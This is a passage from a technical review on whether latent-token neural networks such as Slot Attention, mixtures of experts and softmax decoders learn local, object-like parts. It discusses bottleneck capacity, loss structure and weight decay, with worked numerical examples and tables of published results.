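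The Hierarchical Perceiver, an older model with the same kind of grouping, takes points in their stored order. Images are stored row by row, so each group covers a strip instead of a compact patch. Urbano and colleagues found that grouping points without regard to location significantly reduced performance on spatial data. Their network reconstructs its input, as AROMA's encoder and decoder do, which may be why compact groups helped in their network while the fixed blocks in *AI4Plasma II* raised the error.

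*Atomizer-IO* (Riffaud de Turckheim, Lobry and colleagues, 2026) uses an even stricter rule for satellite and laser measurements of the Earth. Each measurement goes to the token with the nearest anchor, and each output draws on a fixed number of nearby tokens. More distant tokens have a direct weight of exactly zero, which softmax alone can't produce. The rule is partly meant to save computation, because a large scene can contain millions of measurements and each token processes only its own neighbourhood.

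Between these two steps, however, all of Atomizer-IO's tokens exchange information by self-attention, so a measurement at one end of the scene can still affect the output at the other. Built-in rules of this kind fix where a token collects information and where the decoder uses it, but not what the token contains. Replacing single tokens would be a useful test for these models too.

The table compares the designs. "Forced" refers to locality in the connection between tokens and points.

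| Model | What is forced | Penalty | How researchers measured locality | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, standard version | Tokens start at anchors, but attention is free | None in the loss; weight decay unclear | Pictures of contributions and attention weights | Mostly compact on the cylinder, less so on the pipe and pump |
| AROMA | Nothing | KL term | Pictures of attention; replacing one token | Local changes on Burgers' equation; version without KL untested |
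| Image network of Lee and colleagues | Nothing | None listed | Setting one token to zero | Local with cross-attention, global with IPC |
| Transolver | Nothing | Weight decay | Entropy of slice weights; pictures | Recognisable car parts, but about 12 slices share each point |
| Equivariant neural fields, LH-NeF, Atomizer-IO | Distance weighting or nearest neighbours | None needed for locality | Follows from the design | Local connections; tokens may still hold distant information |

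## Does a narrow latent bottleneck make a network split its input into parts?

AROMA and Courant pass nearly all their information about a field through a small set of tokens. This narrow passage, called a bottleneck, could by itself make different tokens represent different parts of the field if no token has room for the whole field. This is hard to test on physical fields because there is no agreed list of parts to compare the tokens with. It is easier to test on images, where researchers can score a network's regions against the true outlines of objects. In this task, called object discovery, the network has to separate the objects in a picture without labels or outlines during training.

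### How Slot Attention divides an image

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced what became the standard method. It compresses an image into a few latent tokens, called slots:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, which include information about position.
2. Each slot starts as a random vector. All the slots draw from the same distribution, so none has an assigned place.
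3. Each slot supplies a query and each grid location supplies a key. At every location, softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one over the slots, so more weight for one slot means less for the others.
4. Each slot takes an average of the features, weighted by its share of each location, and a small network uses that average to update the slot. Steps 3 and 4 run three times.
5. A decoder, the same one for every slot, turns each slot separately into a full-size picture and a mask score at every pixel.
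6. Softmax turns the mask scores into masks. The final colour of a pixel is the sum of the slots' colours there, each multiplied by its mask.

The loss is the mean squared error of the final image. The masks form a partition of unity over the image, as Courant's attention weights do over a flow. But a slot's colours can vary within its mask, whereas a Courant token has one value everywhere.

The direction of the softmax in step 3 matters. In the encoders of AROMA and the Perceiver, each token's weights sum to one over the input points, so several tokens can draw on the same points without affecting each other. Locatello and colleagues tried this version and found that it was much worse at finding objects. Transolver applies the softmax in the same direction as Slot Attention when it forms its slices.

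### Scores on simple scenes

The usual score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two ways of grouping the same pixels. Identical groupings score 100, and random ones score about 0. Locatello and colleagues compared Slot Attention with a control in which an ordinary network produces the slots directly from the feature grid.

| Dataset | Slots | Slot Attention | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
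| CLEVR6 (up to six plain 3D shapes) | 7 | 98.8 | 60.4 |
| Multi-dSprites (up to five flat shapes) | 6 | 91.3 | 60.3 |
| Tetrominoes (three block shapes) | 4 | 99.5 | 25.1 |

The control also had only a few slots and a reconstruction loss, so these were not enough to separate the objects well. How the slots gather information also mattered. Slot Attention still scored 75.5 on CLEVR6 after the researchers removed its learned projections and updates, which left a simple clustering algorithm. Part of the division therefore comes from a clustering procedure built into the architecture.

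The Tetrominoes score excludes one of five training runs, in which the slots split the image into stripes. That run had a much higher training error, so the failure could be detected from the loss.

These scores also exclude background pixels, so a crude division can score well. Suppose a 4,000-pixel image has one 200-pixel object in its left half and another in its right half. If one slot covers the left half and a second covers the right, the ARI is perfect because the two objects are in different groups. Intersection over union (IoU), the area a mask and an object share divided by the total area they cover together, is only 200/2,000, or 10%, for each slot.

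*ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) used IoU and included the background. On the full CLEVR dataset, Slot Attention averaged 36.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points. Locatello and colleagues had already noticed that most of their models spread the background over all the slots.

### When slots follow colour or position

Locatello and colleagues warned that Slot Attention "does not distinguish between clustering objects, colors, or simply spatial regions". The task determines which of these the slots follow, and for plain shapes the three largely coincide.

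Karazija and colleagues covered CLEVR-like objects and backgrounds with 60 materials, such as brick and fabric. Slot Attention's IoU fell to 22.6%. It reached 62.6% when only the background had texture and each object kept a single colour, which suggests that the slots relied on uniform colour. When one material covered everything, the models that had partly worked before tended to assign lighter and darker parts of the scene to different components.

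On the textured scenes, models that reconstructed the image better did not necessarily separate its objects better. GNM had the highest IoU, 42.3%, but one of the largest reconstruction errors, while MONet had the smallest error and an IoU of only 19.8%. GNM draws each object inside a small patch, and Karazija and colleagues attribute its success partly to this built-in locality.

Slots that group parts of an image by colour are not always local. Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022) found in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* that MONet put similarly coloured fragments of several distant objects into one slot. Slot Attention blurred the same textures and separated the objects better than MONet did.

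Slots can also follow position alone. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) tested for this by scoring a fixed division of the image into regular blocks on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, two sets of synthetic scenes with realistic scanned objects. They also scored k-means (a simple clustering method) and their own model, DINOSAUR, both using features from DINO, an image network that another team had trained without labels.

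| Method | ARI without background, MOVi-C | Best overlap, MOVi-C | ARI without background, MOVi-E | Best overlap, MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular blocks | 43.8 | 27.5 | 45.4 | 24.3 |
| Slot Attention | 43.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| k-means on DINO features | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.6 | 39.1 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

"Best overlap" is the IoU between each object and its best-matching mask, averaged over the objects. Slot Attention did no better on either score than blocks that don't depend on the picture. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a common failure, especially for Slot Attention.

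Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, so a slot can summarise a block of pixels with a few numbers, whatever the block contains. Splitting the image into blocks is therefore an easy way to lower the reconstruction error. In object discovery, a tidy spatial division is a bad sign because the masks contain no information about the objects and would stay where they are if the objects moved.

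### How capacity affects the split

A tight bottleneck can favour one object per slot because the parts of an object usually vary together. Suppose a picture has two objects, whose brightnesses a and b vary independently and by the same amount. The network has two slots, each of which holds one number, and a decoder that can only multiply that number by a constant. Each pixel belongs to just one slot.

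- If each slot takes one object, one slot stores a, the other stores b, and the error is zero.
- If one slot takes the left half of both objects and the other takes the right halves, each has to represent both a and b with one number. At best, half the variation is lost.
- If each slot has room for two numbers, both divisions give zero error. So does a solution in which one slot produces the whole picture and the other does nothing.

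A tight bottleneck is less able to force a split into objects when slots can overlap. One slot could store a + b and the other a − b, like the mixed pair of hat functions earlier, and the reconstruction would again be exact although neither slot represents an object. The decoder would have to treat the slots differently, because reconstructing the second object means subtracting one slot from the other. Slot Attention's shared decoder can't do that in this example, because each slot holds only a single number, which doesn't identify the slot.

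In *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*, Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020) varied the capacity of GENESIS, a network that builds an image from several masked components. They trained 90 models on three synthetic datasets, changing how many numbers describe each component's appearance and how powerful its decoder is. They also trained each decoder on its own to see how well one component could reproduce a whole image. The table gives this single-component error on Multi-dSprites, where the training goal was 0.5655.

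| Numbers per component | Weak decoder | Strong decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5885 | 0.6008 |
| 8 | 0.5730 | 0.5697 |
| 16 | 0.5697 | 0.5660 |
| 32 | 0.5676 | Goal reached after 79,000 steps |
| 256 | 0.5674 | Goal reached after 8,000 steps |

With the weak decoder, one component never reached the goal because the decoder itself was the bottleneck, and the full GENESIS model split images into parts at every size from 1 to 256 numbers per component. With the strong decoder, GENESIS split images only when each component had few numbers, roughly eight or fewer, the range where one component alone fell well short of the goal. With more numbers, it consistently used a single component for the whole image, often with good reconstructions. With very few, both reconstruction and segmentation got worse.

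These results don't transfer directly to a network trained only on prediction error. Like AROMA's loss, the GENESIS loss contains a Kullback–Leibler term, which favours leaving spare components unused and may have contributed to the collapse. GENESIS also compares each pixel with each component's colour separately, weighted by that component's mask, so two components can't cancel each other's errors. They can when the loss depends only on the components' sum.

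Other experiments show that it is hard to control how a network splits its input by adjusting capacity. Papa and colleagues changed the slot size in MONet and Slot Attention on textured objects, but this alone did not fix the segmentation. Larger slots improved MONet's reconstructions but made it worse at separating objects. Only changing the architecture led to considerable improvements.

Seitzer and colleagues tested a powerful decoder that predicts an image's features one after another, using the earlier ones as context. With 784 features per image, the decoder collapsed to relying on one or two slots. The ARI was 13.1, compared with 35.8 for 196 features. But making the slots too small could cause the same collapse, probably because a strong decoder can predict much of the image without them.

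*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) describes a robot controller in which Slot Attention compresses 196 image patches into seven slots. Some slots picked out the cube, the goal marker and the robot's arm, while one took 122 patches, mostly of the table. The paper attributes this to competition between slots, which it says assigns each patch to one slot and prevents any slot from taking in the whole image. The softmax that creates this competition doesn't guarantee either effect, because it can split a patch equally among slots or give one slot every patch, as happened in the collapsed models.

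Penalizing the number of slots in use does not reliably solve the problem either. According to *RICOLA* (2026), a method for finding rigid parts in moving 3D objects, such a penalty can conflict with reconstruction and produce degenerate groupings.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

DINOSAUR improved on Slot Attention mainly by having its slots reconstruct the DINO features of each image patch instead of pixel colours. These features are fairly uniform within an object even when its colours are not, so one slot can describe an object with little information. The loss is still a plain squared error.

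Two comparisons support this explanation. When Seitzer and colleagues gave the encoder DINO's pretrained weights but kept pixels as the target, the slots produced stripes. When they trained an encoder from scratch with DINO features as the target, it matched a pretrained encoder on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs (ARI 40.9 against 40.5). The structure came largely from the target, which contained what DINO had learned from a much larger image collection.

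Pretrained features remain a common target. *QASA* (2026) lists the change from pixels to features among the main developments since Slot Attention. *Slot-RAE* (2026) trains only on feature reconstruction. It finds objects better than Slot Attention and the simpler version of DINOSAUR, and about as well as the stronger version from 2022, although setting a record was not its main aim. The choice of features matters. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) reports noisy slot assignments with features from networks trained on image labels. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes existing slot methods as overly sensitive to low-level cues.

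Recent work also suggests that slots may be unnecessary. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that the features of large pretrained networks, especially DINOv2, indicate whether two patches belong to the same object. The paper compared several models and concluded that this ability is "acquired rather than innate", so it comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

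Some of this signal only reflects how close together the patches are. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the probability of two patches of the same object registering as belonging together falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, then levels off above zero. This held for objects of all sizes and on two datasets.

In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested what slots add to such features by connecting four slot methods to language models and asking questions about images. The original patch features did better overall, most clearly at locating an object from a description. On one such test with the language model Phi-4, DINOv2's patch features scored 65.5, while the best slot method, FT-DINO, scored 43.9. The patch features were also better for determining whether two patches belonged to the same object.

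To test whether the regions or the slot vectors were at fault, Dey and colleagues averaged the patch features inside each slot's own mask. For FT-DINO with seven slots, predicting the object's category from this average was 61.2% accurate, compared with 49.1% from the slot vector. With 144 slots, the average was still about nine points better, but for DINOSAUR the two were equal at 62.8%. A slot can therefore cover a useful region and still lose information about it, though the amount lost depends on the method.

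### From objects to physical fields

On the cylinder, Courant's tokens hold 8,192 numbers for a field of about 4,000 values, so they are not a narrow bottleneck. Its affine decoder is much more restrictive. If one token had all the weight everywhere, the prediction would be a constant field, so Courant can't collapse to a single token and still be accurate. This resembles GENESIS with its weak decoder. But the earlier example with values of 100 and −100 shows that two global tokens could in principle be enough, so the decoder encourages a division but doesn't determine which one.

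The pump model's contributions were less compact than the cylinder model's, although the pump model has over 1,000 mesh cells per token and the cylinder model has about 30. If a shortage of tokens were the main cause of locality, the pump model's contributions should have been more compact. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the two models differ in many other ways.

The most compact description of a flow may also be global. Distant points in a periodic wake fluctuate together, and two global modes captured about 95% of the fluctuating energy in the cylinder flow described earlier. A very tight bottleneck could therefore lead a network to learn a few patterns that span the wake rather than local patches.

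Objects in a photograph mostly occupy separate regions, but several influences can act at the same point in a fluid. *When Attention Collapses* (2026) argues that competition between slots suits separate objects but can fail when sources add together. Several slots may then concentrate on the same source, because dividing locations among slots does not separate the sources that overlap there.

Physical fields also have no true outlines to score against. An engineer could mark the wake or the boundary layer with a threshold on some quantity, but the score would depend on the threshold. But the comparison with regular blocks needs no outlines. For Courant, the equivalent is to assign every mesh point to its nearest anchor and measure how much the tokens' regions differ from that division as the flow changes. Regions that matched this division would still be local and could help an engineer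 find the source of an error, but they would not show that the tokens correspond to structures in the flow.

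## Does a plain prediction loss favour local parts?

A small set of tokens can lead a network to divide up a field without determining how. The loss could favour local divisions if they gave lower error than global ones, but in the simplest networks they don't. There is also an old argument that the kind of loss Courant uses leads parts to correct one another's errors instead of specialising.

### Linear networks have no preferred parts

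A linear autoencoder multiplies a field by one matrix to compress it into a few coefficients, then multiplies those by a second matrix to reconstruct the field. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of patterns, which are the columns of the second matrix. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that at every minimum of the squared error, these patterns span the best subspace, meaning that no other subspace of the same dimension reconstructs the training fields more accurately. But the error depends only on the subspace, so many different sets of patterns give the same error.

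Suppose a field has just two places, with the value 3 on the left and 1 on the right. The network has two parts, each with a value at both places. Rotating the parts and the coefficients together gives:

| Rotation | First part (left, right) | Second part (left, right) | Coefficients | Reconstructed field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| 30° | 0.87, 0.50 | −0.50, 0.87 | 3.10, −0.63 | 3, 1 |
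| 45° | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 | 2.83, −1.41 | 3, 1 |

At 0° each part is a single place, and at 45° each part covers both places equally. In every row, the error is zero and the squares of the coefficients add up to 10, so neither the prediction loss nor a penalty on the coefficients' squared size would favour the local parts.

In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) make the general point that any invertible matrix can mix the coefficients, and the reconstruction will still be perfect if the decoder undoes the mixing. Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) avoids this ambiguity only because it also ranks its modes by the energy they capture. In a periodic wake, this ranking selects global modes.

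### What breaks the tie

Applying a nonlinear step to each coefficient separately makes the output depend on the rotation. If a rectified linear unit sets negative coefficients to zero, the 0° row still gives 3 and 1, but the 30° row gives 2.68 and 1.55. This doesn't make the parts local, because a network with four units can use two for each rotated coefficient, one for its positive side and one for its negative side, and reproduce the 30° solution exactly.

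Softmax also restricts the mixing, but it leaves plenty of room. Take a field with the value 10 on the left and 0 on the right, and two tokens whose weights on the right are the reverse of those on the left:

| Weights on the left | Weights on the right | Token values | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 10.1, −0.1 | 10, 0 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 11.25, −1.25 | 10, 0 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | 55, −45 | 10, 0 |

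The prediction loss is the same for all three rows. The blurred weights in the last row need much larger token values, which mostly cancel, so a penalty on the size of the values would differ between the rows.

### Parts from non-negative numbers

The best-known method that learns parts without a sparsity penalty is non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates each image as a weighted sum of parts and allows no negative numbers in the parts or the weights. Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the Parts of Objects by Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, applied it to 2,429 small photographs of faces. Many of the 49 parts it learned resembled eyes, noses and mouths, whereas principal component analysis of the same photographs gave patterns that covered the whole face. They attributed this to the fact that non-negative parts cannot cancel each other when added.

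Non-negativity guarantees local parts only for some data. In the two-place example, suppose the data include the fields (1, 0) and (0, 1). Non-negative parts can build both only if one part covers only the left place and the other only the right. But if every field lies between (3, 1) and (1, 3), those two fields can serve as the parts, and each covers both places.

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, proved that the factorisation recovers the true parts under three conditions:

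- Each image is a sum of parts, and each part is in one of several positions.
- Every part in every position has at least one pixel that nothing else lights up.
- The images include every combination of positions.

One test of the method used 256 pictures of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, with each limb in one of four positions. The method recovered the limbs, but traces of the torso appeared with some of them. This happens because every picture contains exactly one position of each limb, so adding a piece of the torso to all four positions of one limb has the same effect as keeping that piece separate. Softmax decoders can likewise move a constant between the tokens and the offset without changing the result.

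On a different set of face photographs, plain factorisation produced parts that covered most of the face, so the original result depended on the photographs as well as the method. Li, Hou and colleagues (2001) got local parts by adding terms to the objective that favour them, and Hoyer (2004) did so by adding an explicit constraint on sparseness.

Courant satisfies only half of the non-negativity requirement. Its attention weights can't be negative, but some of its token values must be, because Kumar and colleagues standardise each velocity component to have a mean of zero. Contributions can therefore cancel, which Lee and Seung's method doesn't allow.

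### Experts that cooperate and experts that compete

The strongest objection to expecting specialised tokens from a plain prediction loss comes from Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They studied a system of several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that gives each expert a share pᵢ of each training case. The shares come from a softmax, so they sum to one. If expert i outputs oᵢ and the correct answer is d, two natural losses are:

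- **Blended loss:** E = |d − Σpᵢoᵢ|², the squared error of the combined output
- **Per-expert loss:** E = Σpᵢ|d − oᵢ|², the average of the experts' own squared errors

Write y for the blended output Σpᵢoᵢ. In the blended loss, oᵢ appears only inside y, multiplied by pᵢ, so the chain rule gives

∂E/∂oᵢ = −2pᵢ(d − y)

In the per-expert loss, oᵢ appears only in its own term, which gives

∂E/∂oᵢ = −2pᵢ(d − oᵢ)

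The first gradient depends on the experts' combined error, and the second on the individual expert's error. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 12 and 4, so their blend is 8.

| | Blended loss | Per-expert loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 | 20 |
| Gradient for the expert at 12 | −2, so training raises it | +2, so training lowers it |
| Gradient for the expert at 4 | −2, so training raises it | −6, so training raises it |

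Under the blended loss, the expert that outputs 12 moves further from the right answer to compensate for the other expert. If the two outputs reached 14 and 6, the loss would be zero and training would stop, even though neither output was right. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that blending makes experts "cooperate nicely" but tends to use many of them for each case.

The two losses also train the gating network differently. If gᵢ is the score that softmax turns into pᵢ, the gradient with respect to gᵢ is −2pᵢ(d − y)·(oᵢ − y) for the blended loss and pᵢ(|d − oᵢ|² − E) for the per-expert loss. Training on the per-expert loss raises an expert's share when its error is below the weighted average E, while training on the blended loss raises it when giving that expert more weight would move the blend towards the answer, even if the expert's own output is far off.

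Expanding the squares shows exactly how the losses differ:

Σpᵢ|d − oᵢ|² = |d − y|² + Σpᵢ|oᵢ − y|²

The per-expert loss is the plain prediction loss plus a penalty on disagreement between experts that share a case (20 = 4 + 16 in the example). The penalty is zero when one expert has the whole case, or when all the experts with a share agree. So the loss that makes experts specialise contains a structure penalty, although it isn't written as one.

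Courant's loss has the blended form, with attention weights as the shares and token values as the outputs. It omits the penalty on disagreement, which would separate solutions that the prediction loss scores equally. For the field with three anchors described earlier, the prediction loss is zero with either the local tokens or the two global tokens of value 100 and −100, but the disagreement at x = 0.5 is 0.034 with the local tokens and 9,996 with the global ones.

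### How strong is the evidence from expert networks?

Jacobs and colleagues tested their system on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, using two acoustic frequencies as input. They trained it with another variant of the competitive loss, in which the expert that already fits best learns the most. Different experts specialised in different pairs of easily confused vowels. In every simulation with four or eight experts, all but two or three experts ended up with a share close to zero on every case. The system reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as a single network, with the same final accuracy.

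That comparison was with ordinary single networks, not with experts trained on the blended loss. The experiment therefore shows that competition produces specialists, but the claim that blending discourages them is based on the gradients.

In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) found that the gating network's input strongly influenced how the experts divided a task with ten vowels. When the gate received only the acoustic frequencies, the experts divided the vowels roughly by tongue position. When it received the speaker's identity instead, they divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In one typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children.

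In Courant, the attention weights act as the gate, and the query contains only the point's position and its distance from the wall. If the tokens specialise at all, they will therefore probably divide the points by position or distance from the wall. This division can still change with the flow, but the query gives the network no direct way to group points by other properties, such as velocity.

### Why Courant's tokens might specialise anyway

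Slot Attention also trains on the squared error of a blended output, and it separates simple objects quite well, so this loss does not rule out specialisation. Several aspects of Courant's training could encourage specialisation.

One factor that favours local parts is the token's weight, pᵢ, in the blended gradient. The update to a token's value is the error at each point multiplied by the token's weight there, summed over all points. A token with a weight of 0.95 in one region and 0.001 elsewhere therefore learns almost entirely from that region. This helps to preserve a local division once it exists, and Fourier features with anchors may create such a division early in training. The effect is weaker than with separate experts because Courant computes every token's value with the same matrix, so an update for one region changes the values of all the tokens.

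Another is the way that attention weights and values train together. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a single attention output in which training adjusts both the scores and the values. The mechanism is a feedback loop:

1. A token whose value points slightly more in the useful direction than the average gets a higher score.
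2. A higher score means a larger attention weight, so the token's value changes faster than the others.
3. Its value is then even further above the average, and its score rises again.

For a logistic loss, which rewards ever larger outputs, one token provably gets all the weight eventually. The loop requires both softmax and joint training. Without the softmax, the model is an ordinary linear network, whose weights don't concentrate on one token.

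Varre and colleagues extend the result to squared error, where they attribute the concentration to how quickly training converges. Squared error limits the process, because all the gradients vanish once the prediction is right. A small case can be solved exactly. Two tokens start with equal scores and values of 0.05 and −0.05, the scores and values learn at the same rate, and the steps are infinitely small. Training then ends with these weights:

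| Target value | Final attention weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53, 0.47 |
| 2.2 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 5.4 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| 13 | 0.99, 0.01 |

Standardised velocities are mostly between −2 and 2, so in this example the feedback loop would barely concentrate the weights. The loop would be stronger if the tokens' values differed more at the start, and the many shared parameters of a real network might also strengthen it.

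Concentration on one token at one point also doesn't determine which token scores highest at the next point. But one token alone can predict only a constant field, so different tokens should score highest in different places, and if the scores vary smoothly, neighbouring points would usually have the same top token. A plain loss could plausibly produce local parts this way, but nobody has tested this on Courant.

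Other theorems about attention selecting a single token don't apply here. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) held the values fixed and trained only the attention on a two-class task. They proved that, from a suitable starting point, the attention parameters keep growing in a direction that separates one token from the rest in each input. The proof assumes that the loss always falls as the output moves further towards the correct class, so the best weighted average of the tokens is the best single token.

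Squared error violates this assumption because an output can overshoot. If two tokens have values of 5 and 10 and the target is 7, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Giving either token all the weight makes the prediction worse.

A second paper, *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023), extends the theory to cross-attention and to separate query and key matrices. With a linear read-out, the attention still tends to select one token per input, but with a nonlinear one it may have to combine several. Courant's affine read-out is closer to the linear case, but the theory again assumes a loss that can't overshoot.

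### Partition of unity networks

Lee, Trask and colleagues (2021), in *Partition of unity networks*, provide a more direct test, because they trained a partition of space on a blended squared error. Their network predicts

y(x) = Σₖ φₖ(x) Pₖ(x)

where the functions φₖ form a partition of unity and each Pₖ is a polynomial with its own coefficients. If the polynomials are constants, this is a one-head softmax decoder without an offset.

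They tried two kinds of partition. In one, φₖ is the softmax of −|x − cₖ|²/rₖ², with a learned centre cₖ and width rₖ. These φₖ are the weights of the three-anchor example, so locality is largely built in. The other is the output of a deep network ending in a softmax, which can produce partitions of any shape. Training alternates between solving for the best polynomial coefficients and taking a gradient step on the partition.

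On triangular and quadratic waves, the deep version trained on squared error alone had an error below 1% even with many pieces, where standard networks of similar size failed. But several of the partition functions could collapse to nearly zero everywhere. To prevent this, the researchers first trained with a penalty on the squared size of the polynomial coefficients, then removed the penalty for a second phase.

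With the penalty, the network learned nearly separate regions whose boundaries matched the corners of the waves. On the simplest wave, the relative error fell to about 0.00000006. The researchers concluded that a good penalty early in training is important for such partitions. Even with one, no settings they found gave clean partitions in every case.

The penalty favours a clean division indirectly, by limiting the size of the values. It includes neither distances nor the partition, but a function φₖ that is nearly zero needs huge coefficients to have any effect. Blurred weights also require large values, like the token values of 55 and −45 in the earlier example.

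Lee, Trask and colleagues also prove an error bound that shrinks with the diameter of the largest region, so small regions are sufficient for accuracy, though not necessarily required. In practice, the researchers found that smooth functions extending over the whole region trained more reliably than functions with compact support.

### When can a decoder recover the true parts?

One theorem does guarantee the right parts from reconstruction error alone, for a different kind of decoder. Lachapelle and colleagues call a decoder additive if its output is a sum of terms and each term depends on only one block of the latent numbers. They prove that each learned block then corresponds to exactly one true block, under these assumptions:

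- An additive decoder generated the data, and the learned decoder is also additive, with blocks of the same sizes.
- Both decoders are smooth and can be inverted.
- The reconstruction is perfect.
- The true decoder is sufficiently nonlinear, in a precise sense that rules out the rotation problem.
- The true latent values form one connected set, and each block can be recovered from its own term.

The true blocks can be statistically dependent, which many earlier theorems did not allow. The terms are unique only up to constants that sum to zero.

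Lachapelle and colleagues ran experiments on images of two balls in different positions. They scored how well the learned blocks matched the individual balls, with 100 as a perfect match, and averaged the scores over ten training runs.

| Data | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move vertically | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Balls move in both directions, independently | 92.2 | 53.9 |
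| Balls move in both directions, dependently | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both decoders had very small reconstruction errors, so the difference between their results came from the architecture rather than the loss. The researchers left out images in which one ball hides another, because an additive decoder cannot represent them.

In an additive decoder, changing one block can't affect how the output responds to another. A softmax decoder breaks this rule because all its tokens share a denominator. Lachapelle and colleagues note that the softmax masks used in object discovery break additivity.

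The tokens barely affect one another where they don't overlap, so a decoder with local weights is nearly additive. But using the theorem to explain the locality would be circular, because the decoder must already be local for the theorem to apply even approximately.

Courant also fails the nonlinearity condition by a wide margin. The condition requires at least as many output values as latent numbers, plus m(m + 1)/2 more for every block of m latent numbers. For 64 tokens of 128 numbers each, this means 536,576 output values, but a cylinder flow has about 4,000. If the attention weights are held fixed, Courant's output is linear in the token values, and in the linear case rotations make the parts ambiguous.

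Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees that the parts are separate, but not that they are local. A block that controls one ball, for example, affects whichever part of the image the ball occupies.

### Weight decay as a hidden penalty

Courant's loss contains no penalty, but its training may have included substantial weight decay. Weight decay can act as a sparsity penalty when parameters multiply one another, even though it shrinks all the parameters by the same fraction.

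Suppose a network uses two parameters a and b only through their product c, and the penalty is (a² + b²)/2. Since (|a| − |b|)² can't be negative, a² + b² is at least 2|ab|. For a given c, the smallest possible penalty is therefore |c|, reached when |a| and |b| both equal √|c|, so minimizing the squared penalty on the factors amounts to minimizing an L1 penalty on their product.

The difference matters most for small values. If the error is (c − t)²/2 and λ is the strength of the penalty, a squared penalty applied directly to c gives c = t/(1 + λ), which is zero only when t is zero. The penalty on the factors gives c = t − λ when t is larger than λ, and exactly zero when t is between zero and λ. With λ = 0.4, the squared penalty on c turns targets of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14, while the penalty on the factors turns them into 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

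Attention contains such products, since its scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, and its output depends on the value and output matrices only through theirs. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) prove the matrix version of the result in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. A squared penalty on two matrices has the same minima as a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly a matrix passes on one pattern in its input. Penalising their sum drives the weak ones to zero, so the matrix responds to fewer patterns and has a lower rank.

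Kobayashi and colleagues also used AdamW to train language models with 125 million parameters and a vision transformer. In all of these models, stronger weight decay in the attention layers lowered the rank of both products. Some weight decay helped the language models slightly, but more than 0.1 in the attention layers began to hurt them.

Recent work suggests that the effect is modest at ordinary settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the rank fell steadily with stronger decay, but the common setting of 0.1 left the attention matrices close to full rank. A setting of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applied the nuclear norm directly to each weight matrix in models with up to 500 million parameters. These models compressed better than models trained with ordinary weight decay to the same validation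 loss, so ordinary decay had not produced the full effect.

Weight decay favours low rank more strongly when more matrices are multiplied together. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes how weight decay on a chain of L matrices penalises the singular values of their product, each raised to the power 2/L. Courant multiplies three matrices to turn a token into its contribution, so the power is 2/3, which favours exact zeros even more than L1 does. But for the cylinder, the product has only two outputs, the velocity components, so its rank is at most two even without weight decay.

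### Low rank is not the same as local

A nuclear norm limits how many patterns a matrix uses. Rotating those patterns doesn't change the norm, so in the linear example it doesn't favour local parts over global ones.

For Fourier features, low rank could even make attention less local. The query-key product needs full rank to keep all the waves in the similarity bump, and keeping only one or two produces stripes. But local attention doesn't need a high rank if the network can compute suitable queries. In the three-anchor example, queries with only two entries produced local weights.

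Weight decay can affect how concentrated the attention weights are by a more direct route. Take the field with 10 on the left and 0 on the right again, with an offset of 5. Let the score be qk when a token matches the side and −qk when it doesn't, and let the tokens' values be ov and −ov, where q, k, o and v are single parameters. Blurred weights need a large ov, and sharp weights need a large qk. By the result above, the smallest decay penalty for each solution is |qk| + |ov|:

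| Weight of the matching token | qk | ov | Smallest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 50 | 50.1 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 6.25 | 7.35 |
| 0.956 | 1.54 | 5.48 | 7.02 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 5.10 | 7.40 |
| 0.9999 | 4.61 | 5.00 | 9.61 |

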